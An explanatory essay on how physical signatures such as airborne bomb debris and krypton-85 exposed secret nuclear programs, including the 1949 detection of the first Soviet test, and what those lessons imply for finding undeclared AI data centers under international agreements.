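# Physical signatures that exposed secret weapons programs, and what AI development gives off

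## What makes a physical trace hard to hide

On 3 September 1949, a US Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive traces on its air filters. Twenty days later, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The Soviet leadership had wanted to keep the test secret, according to Burr's (2009) edition of declassified documents.

Weapons work uses material and energy, and some of both escapes the site. A signature is a measurable physical trace that an activity leaves outside the place where it happens, such as gas, dust, heat, a tremor in the ground, or sometimes an outbreak of disease. US intelligence agencies collect such traces through a discipline called measurement and signature intelligence (MASINT). Its measurements are appealing because they do not depend on anyone telling the truth. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's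 *MASINT Primer* (2022) describes them as capturing the intrinsic characteristics of an object or activity.

People who draft international agreements to limit AI development now face the same problem with computing. They need to know whether a government could find a large undeclared AI facility. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for such agreements and found that six include satellite searches for hidden facilities.

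A physical trace can reveal where a facility is without revealing what people do inside it, or the reverse. Debris on a filter shows what happened but only roughly where, while a warm roof in a satellite image shows the exact location but very little about the work.

### Uranium, plutonium and what escapes

The nucleus of an atom holds protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines which element it is, and atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. Isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions but very differently in nuclear ones. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus splits. This process, called fission, releases energy and enough new neutrons to split more nuclei.

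The fragments are fission products, lighter atoms such as iodine, cesium, krypton and xenon, many of them radioactive. Each radioactive isotope has its own half-life, the time it takes for half of any quantity to decay, so about a thousandth remains after ten half-lives. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a report for the US Congress, lists half-lives of 5.2 days for xenon-133, 10.8 years for krypton-85 and 16 million years for iodine-129. Xenon-133 falls to a thousandth of its original amount within two months, so detecting it is a sign of recent fission. Krypton-85 stays in the air for decades, so each year's releases add to what is left of earlier ones.

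One of the two ways to make bomb material is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Fuel for ordinary power reactors contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, highly enriched uranium contains 20 percent or more, and weapons usually use about 90 percent. The isotopes are chemically alike, so most plants separate them by their slight difference in weight. They repeat one small step many times, usually with the uranium in a gaseous compound. A little of the gas leaks and reacts with moisture in the air to form dust, which keeps the isotope mix of the machine it came from.

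The other route is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. In a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which stays in the used fuel with leftover uranium and fission products. To extract it, operators chop up the fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. This releases gases trapped in the fuel, including krypton and xenon. These are noble gases, which form almost no chemical bonds, so they pass through the filters and chemical washes that stop dust. A plant can capture them with activated charcoal or extreme cold, but the Office of Technology Assessment considered these methods difficult and less than fully effective.

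The size of a hidden plant's signatures depends on how much material it has to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. By the Office of Technology Assessment's figures, a small reactor that makes 8 kg of plutonium a year gives off about 30 megawatts of heat, enough for infrared sensors on aircraft or satellites to detect. A reprocessing plant of matching size, with good emission controls, would release about 15 grams of technetium-99 and 2 milligrams of strontium-90 a year, which take some of the most sensitive laboratory instruments to detect.

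### Chips, data centers, training and inference

A modern AI model is a program with very many adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets those values by doing an enormous amount of arithmetic on text, images or other data. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Compute can mean the total number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or the capacity to perform them, measured in FLOP per second.

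Developers do this work on AI chips, or accelerators, which carry out many operations at once. They install thousands of these chips in data centers, which are buildings with large power supplies and cooling systems. A common unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia.

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents, at one kilowatt each, draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. That is a third of the heat from the small plutonium reactor. But computing leaves nothing like the fission products, because it doesn't change any atoms. Training and inference can also run on the same chips in the same building.

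### Five tests for an unavoidable signature

Nearly every industrial process leaks something. Even the best filters, the Office of Technology Assessment wrote of nuclear plants, reduce releases without eliminating them. But a leak that exists is a long way from a leak that somebody finds and understands. A signature deserves to be called unavoidable to the extent that it passes five tests:

1. Necessity: nobody can carry out the activity without producing the trace.
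2. Containment: nobody can hold the trace in cheaply.
3. Reach: the trace travels beyond the site, or persists until someone comes to collect it.
4. Contrast: the trace stands out from the background, meaning the level of the same trace already present from natural or legitimate sources.
5. Attribution: the trace points to whoever or whatever produced it.

The same five tests organize everything that follows and apply to every later case, from bomb debris to data centers.

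The closest precedent for these criteria is a checklist for radioactive isotopes in the Office of Technology Assessment's report. By that list, a useful isotope forms in reasonable quantity, does not occur naturally, lasts long enough to measure, moves and collects well, and emits radiation that makes it easy to identify. It also differs from the isotopes already spread by bomb tests and reactor accidents, above all Chernobyl. The checklist covers reach and contrast thoroughly but leaves out what the other side might do to avoid detection, which the report discusses separately as countermeasures.

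Those countermeasures are often ordinary. High-efficiency filters remove almost all particles from ventilation air. Operators can keep liquid waste on site until the volume becomes unmanageable, but a tank could rupture and release far more at once. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a small enrichment plant producing enough material for one or two bombs a year could be quite difficult to detect if it was carefully built and had such filters.

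It still hoped that technologies being developed would make undeclared sites much easier to find. Two decades later, Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, reported that no robust detection system was in operation. He blamed cost, the limits of detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about the signals themselves, and concluded that long-term verification would have to rely on other methods. Environmental sampling has worked best where inspectors already had access, and Kemp's conclusion applies most strongly to the search for undeclared sites.

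Even very sensitive instruments can fail to distinguish a trace from its background. By 1995, laboratories could identify less than a billionth of a gram of plutonium, but many instruments also detected fallout from bomb tests more than thirty years old, which made newer traces harder to distinguish. Natural uranium causes a similar problem because it is everywhere. Inspectors in Iraq found a building whose concrete contained 25 parts per million of it, close to the grade of minable ore. Uranium with an altered isotope mix has almost no natural background, so even a few particles can be significant.

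How easily a trace can be hidden also depends on its surroundings. The 30 megawatts from a small reactor would be conspicuous in empty country but much less so beside a thermal power plant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI facilities from other data centers, and may not always distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

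How easily inspectors can find the source of a trace depends partly on whether water or air carried it. They can follow contamination in a river upstream, but a plume in the air may have taken an erratic path. Uranium itself can sometimes indicate where it was mined, because the share of uranium-234, a rare isotope, varies from ore to ore.

### How often an alarm is right

A method of looking for signatures can miss real activity or raise a false alarm. Its detection probability is the chance that it registers an activity that is taking place, and its false alarm rate is the chance that it signals one when there is none. When the IAEA verifies declared nuclear material at its "high" level, it aims for a detection probability of 90 percent and generally sets the false alarm probability at a small value such as 1 percent. Those figures suit an audit of declared material, but in a search for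 hidden sites the base rate, the share of candidates that are illicit to begin with, matters most.

Suppose an agency screens 10,000 candidate sites, 5 of them illicit, with a method that flags 90 percent of illicit sites and 1 percent of innocent ones. On average, it flags 4.5 illicit sites (0.90 × 5) and about 100 innocent ones (0.01 × 9,995), so about 96 percent of the resulting investigations find nothing. The early American detection network had a similar record. Its 112th alarm led to Truman's announcement, and Burr notes that natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111.

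If the agency then checks each flagged site with a second method that has the same error rates, and the two methods err independently, about 4 illicit sites and 1 innocent site remain flagged. The illicit share of flagged sites rises from 4 percent to 80 percent.

Each alarm multiplies the odds that a site is illicit by 90, which is the detection probability divided by the false alarm rate. The odds start at about 1 to 2,000, rise to 1 to 22 after one alarm and reach 4 to 1 after two.

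| Rule for flagging a site | Illicit sites flagged (of 5) | Innocent sites flagged (of 9,995) | Share of flagged sites that are illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method alone | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Both methods must signal | 4.05 | 1 | 80% |
| Either method signals | 4.95 | 199 | 2% |

If the agency investigates only when both alarms go off, detection falls from 90 percent to 81. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that combining independent methods raises the detection probability. That is true when the agency acts on either alarm, but it also leads to about twice as many wasted investigations. The usual compromise is a cheap wide search followed by a close look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) recommends satellite and aerial images, especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites.

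A lack of detections is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each of five sites has a 90 percent chance of being detected, the chance of detecting all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance of missing at least one.

The assumption that needs the most care is that the two checks are independent. In Iraq, a scientist from a US national laboratory apparently carried particles from that laboratory to several sites, where they contaminated the samples and produced false readings. A second analysis of the same samples would have found the same particles. If half of the false alarms survived the second check, instead of one in a hundred, about 50 innocent sites would stay on the agency's list with the 4 illicit ones, and only 7 or 8 percent of the sites on the list would be illicit.

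These rates all depend on more than the instrument. *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing* (2008), a study of krypton-85 monitoring, puts the probability of detection at 10 percent for a plant separating 100 grams of plutonium a day, 50 percent for 300 grams and 80 percent for 900 grams, with the theoretical false-positive rate held at 0.05 percent.

There are also fewer large data centers to screen. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, but only 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. If the agency screened only 1,000 candidates and the same 5 were illicit, a single alarm would be right 31 percent of the time instead of 4 percent.

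## Bomb debris in the air: the first Soviet atomic test

American scientists first searched the air for signs of a foreign weapons program in 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, gave the physicist Luis Alvarez a week to devise a way of detecting German plutonium reactors from an aircraft. Alvarez chose to look for xenon-133, a short-lived gas produced by fission. Crews collected air over Germany that autumn and found none of the gas. Germany had no working reactor, but the flights alone could not prove this, because they might have missed one. According to *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, Groves's officers used many kinds of source to reach their conclusion about the German program.

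### A detection system with nothing to detect

Much of that intelligence organization disappeared after the war. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, who had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, asked whether anyone was watching for a Soviet test. Navy Secretary James Forrestal assumed that someone was, but a few phone calls showed that no one was, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*.

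Strauss's question sped up an effort that had barely started. In their history, *The Detection of Joe 1* (1966), Northrup and Rock, two scientists in the program, trace it to a letter that the director of central intelligence sent Groves in September 1946. A committee was at work by the following spring. Its plan, the Central Intelligence Group's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1947), was to detect large explosions by sound and ground tremors, then collect and analyze the debris to prove that they were atomic. The committee expected the network to take about two years, but it wanted sampling flights to begin at once because recognizing bomb debris required knowing how radioactive the air normally was.

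General Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, gave the job to the Air Force in September 1947 but provided no money for it. The committee had called the necessary instruments "available, actually or potentially," but in December a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, expressed "grave doubts" about this. Oppenheimer thought that a bomb exploded high in the air would leave particles too few and too small to catch. Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of a small Boston instrument company called Tracerlab, worked through the problem one night in March 1948. He calculated that the vaporized bomb would condense as it cooled and that some of the resulting particles would be large enough for a filter to catch.

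The Air Force could test this within weeks, because the United States was about to explode three bombs at Eniwetok, an atoll in the Pacific. It tried every method it could prepare in time, and its *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948) describes the trials. The table combines the report's findings with ranges from other accounts of debris collected that year.

| Method | Range found in 1948 | Main weakness |
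|---|---|---|
| Sound in the air | 1,000 to 1,700 miles | Scientists understood little about how sound travels through the upper atmosphere |
| Ground tremors | About 500 miles | No long-range signal from an air burst, and no sure way to rule out an earthquake |
| Radiation counters on the ground | About 600 miles | Little debris reaches the ground farther out |
| Paper filters on aircraft | Thousands of miles | A plane has to cross the cloud |
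| Collected rainwater | Thousands of miles | The cloud and the rain have to reach the station together |

Filters worked best because they concentrate debris from a large volume of air. They could reveal radioactive material about a thousand times more dilute than a counter could detect directly, and they collected samples that chemists could analyze. Under a microscope, the particles from Eniwetok included tiny, perfect metal spheres, much as Henriques had predicted.

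The Naval Research Laboratory in Washington found another way to concentrate debris. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (1996), recall that a radiation detector on the laboratory's roof registered more activity whenever it rained. The laboratory's chemists borrowed a method from the city waterworks and added aluminum sulfate to rainwater to form flakes that carried suspended particles to the bottom. Lockhart tried this on old cistern water in the Virgin Islands and recovered fission products from the Eniwetok tests in the expected proportions. A colleague sampled ponds in Alaska in July 1948 and found no fission products. The group took this to mean that the Soviet Union had not exploded a bomb in the air for several years.

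Contamination was a problem here too. When the chemists had their roof scrubbed and collected the next rain, the water was full of fission products that had soaked into the roofing after earlier American tests. So they bought clean aluminum roofs of a thousand square feet each and set them up in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska. Both stations were ready by April 1949.

Money remained short. The Air Force asked for $30 million, but the request was cut first to $12 million and then to $6 million. A Pentagon research committee, chaired at first by Oppenheimer, was willing to fund work on debris and some seismic studies but not acoustic research. The network operating by the summer of 1949 was an interim one that depended heavily on aircraft.

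### Alert 112

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at 7 a.m. local time on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American officials named it Joe-1, after Stalin.

The aircraft were WB-29s, bombers converted for weather reconnaissance. Every three hours the crew depressurized the plane and put a fresh sheet of paper in the filter holder. Nobody had told them why. On 3 September a Geiger counter registered 85 radioactive decays per minute from a sheet exposed at 18,000 feet between Japan and Alaska. A second sheet from the same plane gave 153. The threshold for an alert was 50 per minute, which the Air Force had lowered from 100 on 1 August on the basis of experience.

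The 111 earlier alerts had natural causes. Northrup and Rock add that contaminated planes could also confuse the readings, since some had flown close to the Eniwetok explosions. So the staff in Washington first checked how fast the radioactivity was falling. Most natural radioactivity on a filter comes from the decay products of radon, a gas that seeps out of the ground, and fades within hours, but this radioactivity persisted. Over the Labor Day weekend, the staff kept plotting readings from Alaska and grew surer that the filter held fresh fission products. They still hesitated to call it a bomb, partly because a chart from Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet test.

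More planes went up on Sunday and Monday, and on Monday evening a strong reading from a filter exposed near Japan confirmed that the cloud was real. By 16 September, 92 flights between Guam, the North Pole, California and the British Isles had brought back more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of which gave over 1,000 counts per minute.

By then the cloud was crossing the Atlantic. With Truman's approval, American officials warned the British government, which ordered special flights that collected the debris north of Scotland. Britain had its own sampling program, but Burr notes that its next routine flight was not due until 14 September.

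On Kodiak, the Navy's detector gave a strong signal when rain fell between 6 and 12 September, and again in the following days. The air monitor in Washington responded on 10 September. This evidence was independent of the Air Force's because it came from different instruments, collectors and chemists. The Air Force sent the Naval Research Laboratory a piece of filter paper from the Japan-to-Alaska flight, but it gave only a few counts per minute. The laboratory's chemists set it aside because their rainwater samples gave tens of thousands.

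### A bomb or a reactor accident

Fission products in the air could have come from a bomb or from a burning or ruptured reactor. Those from a bomb are all the same age, because the bomb creates them in less than a millionth of a second, while a reactor makes them continuously for weeks or months.

Tracerlab's chemists, at a new laboratory in Berkeley, dissolved the filters, separated the elements and measured the activity of each isotope. They could not know what share of the cloud a filter had caught. But if it caught the same share of two isotopes, dividing one activity by the other removes the unknown. Each activity falls as exp(-λt), where λ is 0.693 divided by the half-life, so the ratio of the two falls as

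R(t) = R0 exp(-(λ1 - λ2)t)

Here R0 is the ratio at the moment of fission, and t is the time since then. Chemists can determine R0 from known explosions and laboratory irradiations.

Barium-140, for example, has a half-life of 12.75 days, and cerium-144 has a half-life of 285 days. Their decay rates are 0.0544 and 0.0024 per day, a difference of 0.052. If the ratio of barium to cerium has fallen to 60 percent of its starting value, the elapsed time is t = ln(1/0.6) / 0.052 = 0.511 / 0.052, or about 10 days.

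Comparing the dates from several pairs of isotopes can distinguish a bomb from a reactor accident. A single pair isn't enough, because it gives a date for material from either source. Suppose a reactor runs at constant power for 100 days and then bursts. Barium-140 stopped accumulating long before the accident, because it was decaying as fast as the reactor made it, but cerium-144 kept building up. On the day of the accident, the formula would give an age of about 30 days for the barium and cerium. Molybdenum-99, with a half-life of 2.75 days, paired with the same barium would give about 8 days. On the day of a bomb explosion, both pairs would give an age of zero. Tracerlab called these dates "radioactive birthdays," and they agreed in the samples from September 1949.

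Published accounts differ on how precisely the test was dated. According to Invention & Technology, Tracerlab put the explosion at midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, one hour from the actual time. An hour changes the ratio of barium to cerium by about 0.2 percent, which would be very hard to measure from a few scraps of paper, and an error of 10 percent in the ratio moves the date by two days. Officials worked with wider ranges. The Air Force's detection office put the explosion between 27 and 30 August, the Naval Research Laboratory said only that it was probably no earlier than 24 August, and Los Alamos estimated that the debris was no more than a month old. Tracerlab's figure was probably the middle of a range of days and happened to fall very close to the actual time.

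### Doubts inside the government

On 9 September the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman a report offering four explanations for the radioactivity: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gas from the American plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, and waste or an accident at a Soviet bomb plant (Lynch, 2019, *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test*). The volcano was a serious candidate at that point, since one had erupted in northern Japan on 2 September.

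Chemical analysis first ruled out the volcano, because eruptions don't release fresh barium-140. The matching dates then made Hanford and a Soviet accident less likely. One senior scientist recalled that by 14 September, 95 percent of the experts studying the data were convinced that the source was a bomb.

Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, believed that a Soviet reactor had exploded rather than a bomb. A panel under Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, reviewed the evidence with the laboratories and the British. Its members included Oppenheimer, who had doubted that the detection method could work. The panel judged the alternatives to a bomb test technically unlikely. Even the alternative that best fitted the observations would have required enough plutonium to make a bomb, which meant that the Soviet Union would have had bomb material years ahead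 of the forecasts. Houghton writes that Johnson and even Truman still had doubts after the panel reported.

Truman announced the test on 23 September. Officials met that day in the office of one of his aides, and some recommended delaying the announcement by a few days for fuller chemical analysis. The aide then learned by phone that a rumor of the test was about to become public, and told the officials that the statement had to go out immediately.

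### What the debris showed about the bomb

The Air Force's detection office concluded that the bomb had a plutonium core inside a shell of ordinary uranium. Plutonium and uranium-235 split into somewhat different mixes of fragments. Plutonium yields far more ruthenium-106 and silver-111, for example, and the Bush panel's list of identified isotopes included both elements. The evidence for the uranium shell was neptunium-239, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. Tracerlab could not measure neptunium reliably until Los Alamos irradiated a calibration sample over the weekend of 10 September. Reactors also make large amounts of neptunium-239, so it was evidence about the design only once the dates had pointed to a bomb.

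Chemists later extracted a trace of plutonium from the Kodiak rainwater. Its isotope mix pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident, which gave Johnson a second answer that did not depend on dating.

Many claims about the bomb's design went beyond what the debris could show. The chemists' finding of plutonium implied implosion, in which explosives squeeze the core from all sides, because plutonium starts its chain reaction too early in the simpler design that fires two pieces of metal together. The historian Gordin (2010) says that two scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, told Soviet spies that plutonium required implosion. Invention & Technology argues that the resemblance to the Nagasaki bomb showed that the spies had stolen the design, but a bomb that Soviet physicists had worked out for themselves could have left the same isotopes.

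The debris also revealed little about the test's location. By tracing the winds backward, analysts put the source in Asia between the 35th and 170th meridians east, roughly from the longitude of Moscow to beyond Kamchatka. They named the Soviet Union because no other country there could plausibly have built a bomb. They at first found no trace of an explosion in the acoustic and seismic records, so the size of the bomb was uncertain too. When they rechecked the acoustic records, they found weak signals at two stations, which placed the test at Semipalatinsk and gave a force of about 20 kilotons of TNT. Burr reports that the location was eventually accurate to within 100 miles.

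The debris on the filters did not show how many more bombs existed. In October, Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States. According to Gordin, the bomb exploded in the test was the only one the Soviet Union had at the time.

### Why the forecasts were so far out

In July 1948 American intelligence estimated that it was remotely possible the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb by mid-1950, and that the most probable date was mid-1953. The estimate was essentially unchanged a year later. One CIA office repeated it on 20 September 1949, when government chemists had been measuring debris from the first Soviet test for two weeks.

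Outside the agencies, predictions of when the Soviets would have a bomb had ranged from two years to never. Groves settled on 20 years, though he told the Senate in the autumn of 1945 that it might be 40 or 50. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that autumn that it might be six, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* Gordin attributes the spread to how little the forecasters knew. They had two earlier cases to reason from, an American program that had succeeded in three and a half years and a German one that had failed. They had to guess how hard a bomb was to build, how good Soviet scientists were, when the work had begun, how much uranium the country had and how much its spies had learned. Groves was relying partly on having cornered 97 percent of the world's known uranium, a secret he could not share with most of the people he was arguing with.

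Houghton is less forgiving, and argues that American officials thought poorly of Soviet science and so never gave the problem the effort they had given to Germany. Good evidence supports this. CIA officers had collected details of a factory in the Soviet zone of Germany that made purified calcium, which is used in producing uranium metal, but the office writing the estimates did not take them into account. A better-run agency would probably have predicted an earlier date, but it is harder to believe that it could have named 1949, given the number of unknowns on Gordin's list.

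Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October that the estimate had been off by only a few months. That was true of the earliest date given as possible, but not of the date given as probable. Senator Eugene Millikin called the estimate a "very bad mis-estimate."

Analyzing the filters did not require any of these guesses. A chemist measuring barium and cerium did not need to know how much uranium the Soviet Union had or how good its engineers were. But the method could not give any warning, because it could detect a bomb only after the Soviet Union had exploded it.

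### How much was luck

The timing was fortunate, because the Air Force's interim flights and the Navy's rain stations had been running routinely only since the spring. The committee of June 1947 had allowed two years to set up a network, and the test came two years and two months later. If the test had taken place in 1947, there would have been no regular patrols to detect it. Analysts might still have found evidence of it later in old rainwater, as they did for the Eniwetok tests, but the shorter-lived isotopes needed to date it precisely would have decayed.

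A budget cut also threatened the detection network. While the chemists were at work, a review panel that the Pentagon had set up in the spring recommended cutting the detection budget to $1.7 million less than the program had already committed. By 16 September the cut had been approved and an order had gone out to stop further spending. The research board's chairman soon reversed the cut, but if the Soviet test had come a few months later, the network might have been much smaller.

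Other strokes of luck mattered less than they seem to. Under the alert threshold in force until August, the first filter would not have set off an alert, but the second from the same plane would have. The wind carried the cloud toward the patrols, which the Air Force had placed where the prevailing westerlies would bring debris from Soviet territory. Other planes were flying similar routes and could have found the cloud if the plane of 3 September had missed it, and the Kodiak station had standing instructions to process its rainwater whenever its air filters showed anything unusual. Friedman and colleagues believe that most of the 75 or so ground detectors their laboratory had run in 1948 would also have picked up the test if they had still been operating.

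Whether it rained at Kodiak on any given day was a matter of chance, but the cloud took more than a week to pass. The British samples depended more on the first alert, because the special flights would not have taken place without it. Once the network was running, it was likely to detect the test. Chance had more effect on how soon the Americans knew and how good their samples were.

Soviet leaders did not know that the network existed, and learned how it worked only later, from spies at the British Embassy. Knowing earlier would have been of limited help, because a bomb fired in the open releases debris into the air, and in 1949 nobody had yet contained a nuclear explosion underground. After the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the two superpowers tested underground, where rock traps nearly all of the kind of particles that the paper filters had caught. Today's monitoring stations still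 collect particles, but to detect underground tests they depend mainly on radioactive gases that leak through the rock.

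## Krypton-85: the gas released when plutonium is separated

A country must separate plutonium before it can test a plutonium bomb, so the gas released during separation can reveal a weapons program before there is any bomb debris to detect. Separation is hard to find in other ways. Schoeppner (2018) points out in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* that a reactor has a recognizable shape and gives off heat, while a reprocessing plant can look like any other industrial building. He cites a design for a crude plant that a country could fit into an existing factory within four to six months, using steel tanks like those in dairies and wineries. The plant could separate about 8 kg of plutonium a week.

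### From the fuel rod to the air

*Krypton-85 in the atmosphere* (Korsakov and Tertyshnik, 2013) reports that about 3 atoms of krypton-85 form for every 1,000 heavy nuclei that split in a reactor. Nearly all of the gas stays in the solid fuel until the fuel is reprocessed. *Simulation of atmospheric krypton-85 transport* (Roß, 2010) reports that less than 1 percent escapes while the fuel rods are intact, 2 to 6 percent when the plant opens and chops them, and the remaining 94 to 98 percent when acid dissolves the fuel. An operator cannot avoid dissolving the fuel, because the plutonium is scattered through it. Using molten salt instead of acid makes little difference to the release.

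One becquerel (Bq) of radioactivity is one decay per second, and a terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion becquerels. Fuel holding 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium contains about 7.5 grams of krypton-85, or 110 TBq, according to IAEA figures that Schoeppner reproduces. In routine operation, all of the krypton-85 leaves through the stack, while only about a ten-millionth of the plutonium gets past the filters.

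Only radioactive decay removes krypton-85 from the air, at about 6 percent a year, because rain does not wash it out. An aircraft can therefore collect it weeks after it is released, and a laboratory can measure it months later. Most of the radioactive xenon, by contrast, decays while the used fuel is cooling in storage.

The drawback is that krypton-85 from earlier releases also stays in the air. By Roß's figures, the atmosphere held about 5.4 million TBq in 2005, nearly 50,000 times what a plant releases in separating 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium.

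### Trapping the gas

Chilling the exhaust until its gases separate can capture 99 percent or more of the krypton. Plants in the United States and Japan have tried this but never adopted it for routine use. Ozone can build up in the cold equipment and explode. Activated charcoal is simpler, but it can catch fire when the operator heats it to recover the krypton. The exhaust also contains about ten times as much stable xenon as krypton, and the xenon takes up space in the charcoal. No regulation requires plants to capture krypton-85, because the dose to people downwind is so small. Schoeppner believed that no existing plant captured it.

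Capturing krypton-85 might be easier at a small secret plant than at a large commercial one, because there is much less exhaust to treat. Roß thinks charcoal cooled with liquid nitrogen might work for very small amounts of fuel. If it captured 99 percent, about 1 TBq would escape for each bomb's worth of plutonium. The operator could also build a tall stack or hold the gas until the wind was favorable. Storing the fuel first is less attractive, because krypton-85 takes almost 11 years to decay by half.

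### Estimating Soviet plutonium production

Krypton-85 was a much better signature at the start of the Cold War, when there was hardly any in the air. Turkevich, Winsberg and colleagues (1997) report in *The radioactivity of atmospheric krypton in 1949–1950* that its activity rose from less than 5 decays per minute per liter of krypton in the mid-1940s to around 100 by the end of the decade. Since krypton makes up about one millionth of air, the later figure is about 0.002 Bq per cubic meter of air. By 2010 the level in the Northern Hemisphere was 1.36 Bq per cubic meter, about 700 times higher.

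In 1949 the American plutonium plant at Hanford released krypton-85 for a detection trial called Operation Bluenose. British Canberra aircraft then flew secret missions over the Soviet Union, usually above 6 km, and pumped air into pressure bottles in the bomb bay for laboratories in Britain to analyze. At that height, gas released in different weeks had mixed, so the samples were useful for estimating how much plutonium the Soviet Union had separated in total, but much less useful for locating the plants.

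The program, by then known as Music Programme, ended in 1958, when the two governments concluded that the Soviet Union had enough weapons for almost any war plan. Similar flights continued well into the 1960s. In 1986 three American scientists outside government, Frank von Hippel, David Albright and Barbara Levi, used published measurements to make their own estimate of the Soviet plutonium stockpile. They took the krypton-85 in the atmosphere, corrected for decay, and subtracted what known American production had released. Most of the remainder was Soviet, and they divided it by the krypton released per kilogram of plutonium to estimate the stockpile.

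The accuracy of the secret estimates is hard to judge. NonPro Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarizes a declassified American assessment from about 1961. The assessment put Soviet production of weapons-grade uranium-235 at 76,000 kg, but for plutonium it reported only that the evidence led to differing estimates. The summary does not mention krypton, but it suggests that more than a decade of air sampling had not settled how much plutonium the Soviet Union had.

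The method has two built-in sources of error. The first is the ratio of krypton-85 to plutonium, which varies with the fuel and how long it spent in the reactor. Roß gives a range of 10 to 50 TBq per kilogram of plutonium, so an analyst who knew nothing about the fuel could be wrong by a factor of five. Weapons programs generally remove fuel early, which narrows the range. The second is subtraction, which magnifies errors. If American plants had released three quarters of the gas and the analyst's figure for them was 10 percent too low, the Soviet estimate would be 30 percent too high.

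### Measurements near Karlsruhe and Tokai

Measuring krypton-85 is slow. A typical station draws about 10 cubic meters of air through cold charcoal over a week and recovers about 5 milliliters of krypton. A laboratory then counts the decays in that sample. *Modelling 85Kr datasets with python for applications in tracer hydrology* puts the measurement uncertainty at about 3 percent. *Krypton-85 datasets of the northern and southern hemisphere* (Kersting, Schlosser and colleagues, 2020) compiles about 8,000 such measurements from 11 stations over 60 years, mainly to help scientists date ice and groundwater.

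The best field test of krypton-85 detection took place around a pilot reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe in Germany. Between 1985 and 1988, researchers took weekly samples at five distances from the plant and compared them with its operations. Their detection rates were for the separation of 4 kg of plutonium a week. The plant's fuel released about 28 TBq of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium, twice as much as fuel containing weapons-grade plutonium would, so the rates also apply to 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a week.

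| Distance from the plant | Chance that a weekly sample detects 8 kg a week | Smallest detectable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 km | 80–90% | 2 g a week |
| 5 km | 70% | 40 g a week |
| 39 km | 40% | 200 g a week |
| 130 km | 15% | 1,000 g a week |

The last column is easy to misread. At 130 km the instruments could detect a plant separating 1 kg of plutonium a week, but in 85 percent of weeks they would miss even a plant separating 8 kg, mostly because the wind was blowing the gas elsewhere. If each week's weather were independent, a station at that distance would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the larger plant within ten weeks. By then the plant would have separated 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure.

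The researchers reported false alarms in fewer than 3.5 percent of samples at distances up to 40 km, though Roß gives 9.9 percent for the 40 km station. Even the lower rate could produce one or two false alarms a year at each station.

*A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing* used a stricter threshold for samples taken at Tsukuba, 60 km from Japan's Tokai plant. A sample counted as a detection only if its krypton-85 was at least 0.14 Bq per cubic meter above background, or 3.4 times the normal scatter. Even so, the detection rate for 900 grams a day, or 6.3 kg a week, was 80 percent, double the Karlsruhe rate for a larger output at a shorter distance. The study found that weather influenced detection most. The smallest output it detected was 45 grams a day, with a probability of 0.6 percent.

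### How far one bomb's worth of gas can spread

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the area in which a sample could reveal a plant. Separating 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium releases 112 TBq of krypton-85, at 14 TBq per kilogram. Diluted to the Tsukuba threshold of 0.14 Bq per cubic meter, that fills 8 × 10^14 cubic meters of air. If the gas mixes through the lowest kilometer of the atmosphere, it covers 800,000 square km, slightly more than the area of Turkey.

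The gas could cover that much ground only if it spread evenly. A real plume concentrates gas in its core at levels far above the detection threshold, and its wide edges are too thin to detect.

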